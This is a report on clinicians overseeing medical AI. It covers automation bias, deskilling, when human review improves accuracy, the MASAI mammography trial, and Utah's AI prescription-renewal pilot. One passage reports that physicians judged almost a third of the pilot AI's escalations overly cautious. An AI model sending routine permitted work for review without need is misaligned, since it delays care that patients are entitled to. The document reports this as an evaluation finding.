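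If so, the experiments may overstate how well clinicians catch errors. The AI was wrong in 30 percent of the main set of labelled mammograms, in 22 percent of the message drafts and, for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice, in half of the six cases. The head CT software in the Moscow study missed a bleed in only about one scan in 76. A radiologist who sees a missed bleed once in several shifts has much less reason to stay alert than a volunteer who sees an error every few minutes. But she may take more care with a real patient than a volunteer does with a test case.

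### Do explanations help?

One common proposal is to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer, so that they can find the flaws in bad answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three received GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in different formats.

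| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 correct | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

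Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but the figures only weakly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Part of their advantage probably came from better advice, since the model was right more often when it had to reason in steps. Some advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant when they used only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

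The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. Seeing four alternatives may have made the first diagnosis seem to have been fairly compared with the others. However, the percentages for wrong advice are based on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not the same for each format. Radiologists were about as likely to follow the advice when the accompanying explanation was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that many of them were not using the explanation to check the advice.

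*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, varied how much explanation radiologists received and which attitude toward AI the researchers encouraged. Across all versions, radiologists were right in 78 percent of decisions when the AI was right and in 28 percent when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

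An explanation is more useful when it makes the AI's output easier to check. If the software lists a patient's kidney function as normal and links to the blood test, the doctor can verify the claim in seconds. A paragraph of plausible reasoning takes longer to read and may not help her tell whether the facts in it are true.

### Training and warnings

The AI Act relies partly on training, which hospitals will have to provide for the people who oversee high-risk systems. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but flawed recommendations still misled them. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

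Skill in the medical task seems to offer more protection. In the 2023 experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong labels more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the wound study, good performance without AI, more experience and relevant qualifications were associated with more accurate decisions, while trust in AI made no significant difference. The wound study's associations are with overall accuracy, not specifically with catching errors. But in an earlier study of the same task, Kücking (2024) found that non-specialists were the most susceptible to automation bias, even though they had the most to gain from the AI. A hospital that uses software to let less specialised staff do a specialist's work is therefore relying on the people least able to notice the software's mistakes.

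More specific warnings may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a green, amber or red light based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

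This is one of the few remedies tested in a randomised comparison, but the warning comes from other AI models. If all three rating models make the same mistake as the first model, the light will be green and the physician will have an extra reason to accept the error. The trial also combined both kinds of information, so it can't show which one helped.

Training that only taught clinicians to override the AI more often would correct some of its errors and add new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the gullet for early cancer disregarded correct AI advice in 16 percent of cases and reached a wrong diagnosis. In the mammography pilot, radiologists who disagreed with the AI were wrong 70 percent of the time.

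### Recording one's own judgment first

Another remedy is to require the clinician to commit to an answer before showing her the AI's, so that she cannot anchor on it. Liu and colleagues describe a framework for supervising trainees that works this way.

The evidence is mixed. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin conditions, then saw advice from a fictitious AI and could change their answers. Wrong advice reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' average confidence rose by 5.7 points.

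*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reported a better outcome. Clinicians of varying seniority made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing a real AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 79 percent of those and were nearly always right to do so. When the AI contradicted a correct first diagnosis, the reported figures imply that clinicians kept their answer about 30 times and abandoned it 13 times. Professors accepted the AI's answer less often than trainees did.

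Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so neither can show whether answering first makes people more resistant to wrong advice. But the general practitioners' results show that answering first isn't enough to protect them.

The more certain benefit is the record it creates. An override rate measures how often people rejected the software's output, but not what they would have decided without it. If every case has a first and a final answer, a safety officer can find the patients whose diagnosis changed after the AI's advice and check later which answer was right. Recording both answers takes extra time, so a busy department might do it for a random sample of cases.

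### Losing the skill to check

If skill in the task is the best protection, anything that erodes it will also weaken oversight. The main clinical evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect these growths in late 2021. They looked at 1,443 patients whose doctors worked without AI, and compared those examined in the three months before it was introduced with those examined in the three months after.

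Before the centres introduced the AI, their doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without the AI, the figure was 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

A comment quoted by Scimex called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez is more cautious, because before-and-after comparisons are open to other explanations. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022. Other things, such as staff workload, could have changed at the centres over those months, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI to reveal such a change.

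The cause might also be reduced attention rather than lost skill. Doctors used to a screen that highlights suspicious areas may search less carefully when it is off, and they might recover within a few days of working without it. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose an ability. Either problem would be bad for patients examined without the software, but a doctor who has lost skill needs practice, while one who has become less attentive may only need time to adjust.

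Lost skill would matter for oversight even if the software were never switched off, because the clinic needs doctors to catch the growths the software misses. Suppose the software overlooks 50 adenomas in a year, and a doctor working well alone would have found 20 of them. If her unaided detection fell by a fifth, as it did in relative terms in Poland, she would find 16. The clinic would probably not notice the four extra misses, because the software would be finding many growths she used to overlook, and the overall detection rate could still be higher than before the clinic introduced it.

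The effect could be greater for people who are still learning. Liu and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI before they have learned to reason through a case themselves. These trainees have no earlier skill to regain, and in 15 years some of them will be the senior doctors who audit the software and decide whether to suspend it. The prediction of a greater effect is based on how people learn, and no study has yet followed trainees long enough to test it.

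A hospital can find out whether its staff are losing skill only by testing them without the software. The simplest way would be to switch it off on certain days and compare results over time, but patients treated on those days would lose whatever benefit it brings. Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies would avoid this problem. Each doctor could review 30 recordings a year with no marks on the screen, including some that show growths the software had missed, and the hospital would learn how many growths the doctor can still find.

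## Does human review make the final decision better?

Human review improves an AI's decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Experiments suggest that clinicians usually do better with AI advice than without it. But when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, their review tends to make its answers worse.

Review can improve decisions even when reviewers miss many errors. The primary care doctors who missed two thirds of the flawed message drafts still caught the other third, which was a net gain if they rarely made good drafts worse.

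### The break-even error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. After review, e(1 − c) of the original errors remain and she has added (1 − e)s new ones, so the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

That is lower than e only if

ec > (1 − e)s.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the software's errors and spoils 5 percent of its correct outputs. If the software is wrong in 20 percent of cases, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 100 errors and introduces 40, and the error rate falls to 14 percent. If a better version is wrong in only 5 percent of cases, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, corrects 25 errors and introduces 47 or 48, and the error rate rises from 5 to 7.25 percent. Review reduces errors only when the software's error rate is above s/(c + s), where c is the share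 of errors the reviewer corrects and s is the share of correct outputs she spoils. For this reviewer, the threshold is about 9.1 percent.

The more accurate the software is, the fewer of its correct outputs a reviewer can wrongly change before review adds more errors than it removes. For a reviewer who corrects half of the software's errors, the limit is about 2.6 percent of correct outputs when the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and about 0.5 percent when it is wrong in 1 percent.

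The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. To allow for severity, let r be the average harm from an error the reviewer corrects, divided by the average harm from an error she introduces. Review then reduces total harm if ecr > (1 − e)s. With the 5 percent software, r must exceed 1.9. A radiologist checking head CT scans could well meet that condition if she mostly finds bleeds the software missed, and her own mistakes are mostly false alarms that a second scan clears up. If she mostly removes false alarms but occasionally dismisses a real bleed, r could be far below 1, and review might increase total harm even while reducing the number of errors. The Moscow radiologists found the bleeds the software had missed but dismissed 12 that it had marked.

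Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the software with the 5 percent error rate marks 200 of 1,000 cases as uncertain, and gets 40 of those wrong, along with 10 of the other 800. If the reviewer sees only the uncertain cases, she corrects 20 errors and spoils 8 correct outputs. That leaves 38 errors, compared with 50 if she reviews nothing and about 72 if she reviews everything. The drawback is that no one checks the other 800 outputs, so the 10 errors among them reach patients. The calculation also assumes that she does as well on the uncertain cases as on the rest, although many of them will be difficult for her too.

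### The formula applied to 46 physicians

Few studies publish enough detail to fill in all three numbers, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) does. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and cited sources from CORA, an assistant built on a language model. The physicians' error rate fell from 29.2 to 17.4 percent.

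That is a large improvement, but the study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 percent. The physicians corrected 31 of those errors (c is about 34 percent) and gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (s is about 10 percent). Their break-even point was therefore about 24 percent, roughly twice CORA's error rate. Using CORA's answers unchanged would have produced fewer errors than letting the physicians decide.

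In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and she did not adopt CORA's correct one, so "spoiling" is a slightly misleading word for what happened. Rejecting good advice is the opposite of automation bias, and a warning to be more sceptical of AI could have made the result worse. In another 44 cases, the physician and CORA both started out wrong, and none of those cases ended with a correct answer.

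The physicians were answering exam questions and could not look anything up. No one answered a second time without seeing CORA's advice, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. Neither problem affects the comparison between the physicians' final answers and CORA's own, at least for questions of this kind.

### Clinicians, AI and both together

The best-known trial of doctors using a language model is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

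Physicians had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI (95 percent interval 2 to 30).

Doctors in the trial typed their own questions to GPT-4 and were not asked to review its answers. For GPT-4's solo attempts, however, the researchers had carefully developed the prompt. Some doctors may therefore never have seen an answer as good as the ones GPT-4 produced alone, although many people took the result to mean that doctors had ignored better answers.

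In later trials, clinicians benefited more from the AI's advice but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration, which gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises both trials, clinicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. Neither trial showed a clear advantage for the combination over the AI alone. Cusacovich and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between AI-assisted family doctors and the AI alone.

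Current models have raised the standard a reviewer has to meet. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with several models on about 150 primary care cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests, against the physicians' 66.9, and 86.6 for initial treatment, against their 61.2. In one set of ratings, 4.7 percent of Opus's answers were poor or very poor, against 20.7 percent of the physicians'. The study centres on a commercial product, Doctorina, and these figures don't show how physicians would do with the models' help. But a rate of poor answers near 5 percent is in the range where the reviewer in the first example did harm.

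The table shows how differently a combination can turn out. The last two rows come from experiments outside medicine.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written diagnostic cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | Goh and colleagues |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | 87.5% | 83% | Chanda and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 |
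| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, used the hotel and bird results to illustrate a pattern across 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either people or AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit the Moscow hospitals, where the radiologists were far more accurate than the software.

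Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments because most studies never tested the AI alone. Both averages combine results from doctors, students, crowdworkers and others.

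There is much less evidence on clinicians specifically. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians using a language model scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher. However, the researchers estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

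### Which comparison matters?

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should ask whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, because they learn little about clinical practice from contests between AI and physicians. Comparing physicians with and without AI is right for a hospital whose doctors will make the decision anyway. A reviewer who is wrong 17.4 percent of the time with CORA does worse than CORA alone, which is wrong 12.5 percent of the time, but her patients are much better off than when she worked without it and was wrong 29.2 percent of the time.

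*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a large trial in which software read hospital patients' electrocardiograms (heart recordings) and warned physicians about those at high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6 percent of those whose physicians could receive warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The trial could not compare physicians with AI alone, because the software only identified patients at risk and the physicians had to work out why they were at risk and what to do.

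The comparison with AI alone matters when a hospital or insurer could realistically let the software decide alone. For example, an insurer choosing whether a nurse should check automatic approvals needs to know whether the checks would correct more errors than they introduce.

The effect of human review can change as reviewers get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. If they had learned to recognise its correct findings, they rejected fewer of those and review improved. If they had stopped looking closely, they caught fewer of its errors and review got worse. Agreement rates are the same in both cases,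 so a hospital would need to know which patients really had a clot to tell whether review had improved.

### What happened in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can share work safely comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

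With AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. The remaining worry was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. In January, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent under double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer.

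Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. This claim is a little stronger than the trial's main result. The true interval cancer rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher than in the other group, so the trial showed that AI was not unacceptably worse, but did not show that it was better.

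Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers may have been due to appear later, in which case finding them early could save lives. Some may never have caused harm, so those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

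At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that human review is unnecessary. It shows that for most women a second radiologist added little once the AI had sorted and marked the images. A Norwegian analysis in *Performance across different versions* suggests how many cancers would be missed without the remaining radiologist. The version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the AI had cleared everything below that score on its own, it would have missed about one in eight of these cancers, or about one in fifteen with a newer version.

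### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argue that doctors and AI should stop working on the same judgment at the same time. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three arrangements they propose for radiology. In the first, the AI prepares the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI then drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, such as clearly normal scans, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

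Their reason is that joint review wastes some of the AI's accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study where an AI outperformed 78 percent of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, yet giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave its findings too little weight. Its advice helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore suggests selective review, as in the example of the 200 uncertain cases. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are uncertain.

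*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* makes a similar but more cautious proposal. AI alone did better than doctors reading the scans with or without its help, and the researchers suggest that it could diagnose groups of patients for whom its confidence is high. Doctors would still assess the results before deciding on a biopsy.

Some broader evidence supports dividing the work. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they did not correct for testing many such factors and can't show that the division caused the improvement. Another meta-analysis, covering 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, provides evidence against dividing the work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians did better when they considered the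 AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. This is stronger evidence against the first two of Rajpurkar and Topol's arrangements than against the third, in which some cases never need a handover.

### What test cases leave out

Critics reply that the AI's lead comes partly from how researchers test it. Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not justify diagnosis without a physician. In their cases, clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. A real patient may say she has been "a bit tired" and mention only on her way out that she has been coughing up blood. A score of 92 percent on written summaries does not measure whether the AI would have obtained that fact.

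Scoring can exaggerate the AI's advantage. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5 to 70.0 percent after reading an AI's recommendations. But the scoring rewarded completeness, and doctors usually write short notes about what matters most. Many of the cases also came from hospital specialties outside the physicians' normal work.

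Unusual patients are another problem. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI is reliable for common conditions but fails on rare ones that were scarce in its training data. They cite software for detecting wrist fractures that produced many false alarms in children, whose bones still have growth plates. If AI took over the routine cases, clinicians would get only the hardest ones and lose the everyday practice that keeps them competent. Toma and Yusupov also object, correctly, that population statistics can't provide certainty about one patient, but a doctor's experience can't either.

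Accountability is separate from accuracy. Sánchez notes that an identifiable, licensed clinician answers for their own judgment, while responsibility for an AI's output is spread among the companies and people who develop, buy and use it. A patient might reasonably want someone to answer for a decision even if that person's involvement made it slightly less accurate.

These are good reasons to have a doctor question and examine the patient and check for signs that the patient differs from those in the AI's training data. They are weaker reasons to let her overrule the AI on a narrow question that it answers better than she does. The argument for separate roles is therefore most convincing for tasks such as reading screening images, where the input is standard and a later diagnosis shows whether the doctor or the AI was right. It is much less convincing for a first consultation, where much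 of the doctor's effort goes into working out what the question is.

### Do the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes?

To decide how to divide work between doctors and an AI system, a hospital needs to know whether they make the same mistakes, not just how accurate each is. If two AI systems are each right in 90 percent of cases, but one fails on the same patients as the doctors and the other on different patients, only the second would be much use as a check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a language model. Clinicians and the AI would assess the same past cases separately, and experts would judge both against the correct answers.

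In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician therefore makes 95 errors and the AI makes 75. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases, so some patients are probably difficult for both. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would still make those 15 errors.

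Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements between the first clinician and the AI to a second clinician, who judges the case independently. In the example, the second clinician would have to side with the right answer in more than 57 percent of the 140 disagreements for the arrangement to beat the AI alone. This may be difficult, because either a colleague or a capable AI got each of these cases wrong.

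The clinician's and the AI's judgments can also stop being independent once the two start working together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from the *From Tool to Teammate* trial. The AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it gave its opinion second, compared with 3 percent when it went first. A hospital could mistake this agreement for confirmation. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own view first, and hospitals to repeat the test with clinicians using the AI and again after every major update.

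No hospital appears to have published such an audit, and a reliable one would need a very large number of cases. Suppose a hospital accepted an AI only if the audit showed, with statistical confidence, that the AI and its clinicians shared no more than 1.2 times as many errors as chance would predict. At the error rates in the example, even a clinician and an AI whose errors were completely unrelated would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

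## When may medical AI act without a clinician's approval?

Regulators let a few AI systems act without a clinician's approval, but only on narrow tasks. Utah is testing whether AI can also renew prescriptions, with doctors checking every renewal at first and only a sample later. Its pilots are still too small to show that serious errors are rare.

### Systems that already report alone

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An assistant in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor has to read the photographs. In a trial with 900 patients, the software was right for roughly nine in ten of those with more than mild retinopathy and a similar share of those without it.

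The FDA limited the software to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it requires clinics to use a particular camera. Patients with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision need to see an eye specialist instead. These conditions also limit the harm from mistakes. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, and the next test can often catch a missed case because the disease usually develops slowly.

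Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, software that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may do so only when it finds no abnormality, with high confidence. Radiologists read all the others. Rajpurkar and Topol propose this kind of division of work between AI and clinicians. If the software wrongly clears a patient, nobody checks the error.

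### Utah's legal waiver

Renewing a prescription is a treatment decision, which state and federal laws reserve for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test a product. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved programme for AI prescription renewals, a partnership with Doctronic (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service.

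The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the company may request one extension of up to a year. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

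The waiver also protects clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber on a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the state would therefore permit nominal sign-off, since a physician's name could appear on a prescription she has never seen.

To renew a blood pressure drug, a patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change the dose.

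The software must pass the case to a physician if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can also send it to a physician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. In a May policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease. The memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin,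 and doctors use thyroid tests to adjust levothyroxine doses.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10 percent of renewals each month |

Two published accounts of these phases differ from the agreement. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean about 2,250 reviews across the agreement's nine classes. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample in phase two, but the agreement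 requires physicians to review every decision in that phase.

In phase one, the physician must approve a prescription before the patient gets the drug. By the time the physician reviews a case in phase two, the patient may already have taken the tablets. The physician can still phone the patient and stop the drug, which helps if the danger builds up over weeks but may be too late if the first dose causes a bad reaction.

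The agreement specifies what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. It sets no score that the AI must reach before the next phase begins, so the state must judge whether to proceed.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases, and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 31 percent of those escalations overly cautious.

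Out of 100 requests, the AI would renew 72 and escalate 28. The first physician would agree with about 65 or 66 of the renewals and question the rest. About 19 of the escalated requests would need a physician, and the other nine would not.

The company also reports that either the first physician or a second one found 97 percent of the recommended renewals appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The rate might have been lower if a second physician had also reviewed the 91 percent that the first had not questioned.

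Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, so they may have had a reason to be lenient. They also judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent stomach ulcer and the patient did not mention it, the physician could agree with a dangerous renewal. The state has started an independent review, but an outside physician who saw only the same information would also miss the ulcer.

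After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

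Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so might spare patients some unnecessary delays, but it would weaken the evidence from phase one, because some of the 250 patients would have used a more cautious version than the one that later acts alone.

### What can 250 reviews show?

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^250. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

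(1 − p)^250 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012.

The true rate of serious errors could therefore be as high as about 1.2 percent. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of cases, here 250. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include roughly 1,200 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to rule out one this high.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate |
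|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Completing phase two without a serious error would lower the limit to 0.24 percent. This assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they caught only a third, as the primary care doctors did with flawed message drafts, the limit after 250 cases would be about 3.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the first patients resemble later ones. People who try an AI service early may be healthier or better at describing their medicines. With 192 drugs on the list, each will have few patients. If ten of the 250 took blood thinners and all ten renewals were free of serious errors, the serious error rate for that group could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Reviewing 250 patients in each drug class would have given much better evidence on the most dangerous drugs.

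Sampling in phase three would be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. A 5 percent sample would include one of these errors about every ten months, and in that time about 20 patients would receive a seriously wrong renewal. A complaint or an alert pharmacist might reveal the problem sooner.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and interactions. Otherwise, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

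State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began, and says that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not answer the board's concern about the later phases, when the AI would renew prescriptions without prior review. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the pilot on its own.

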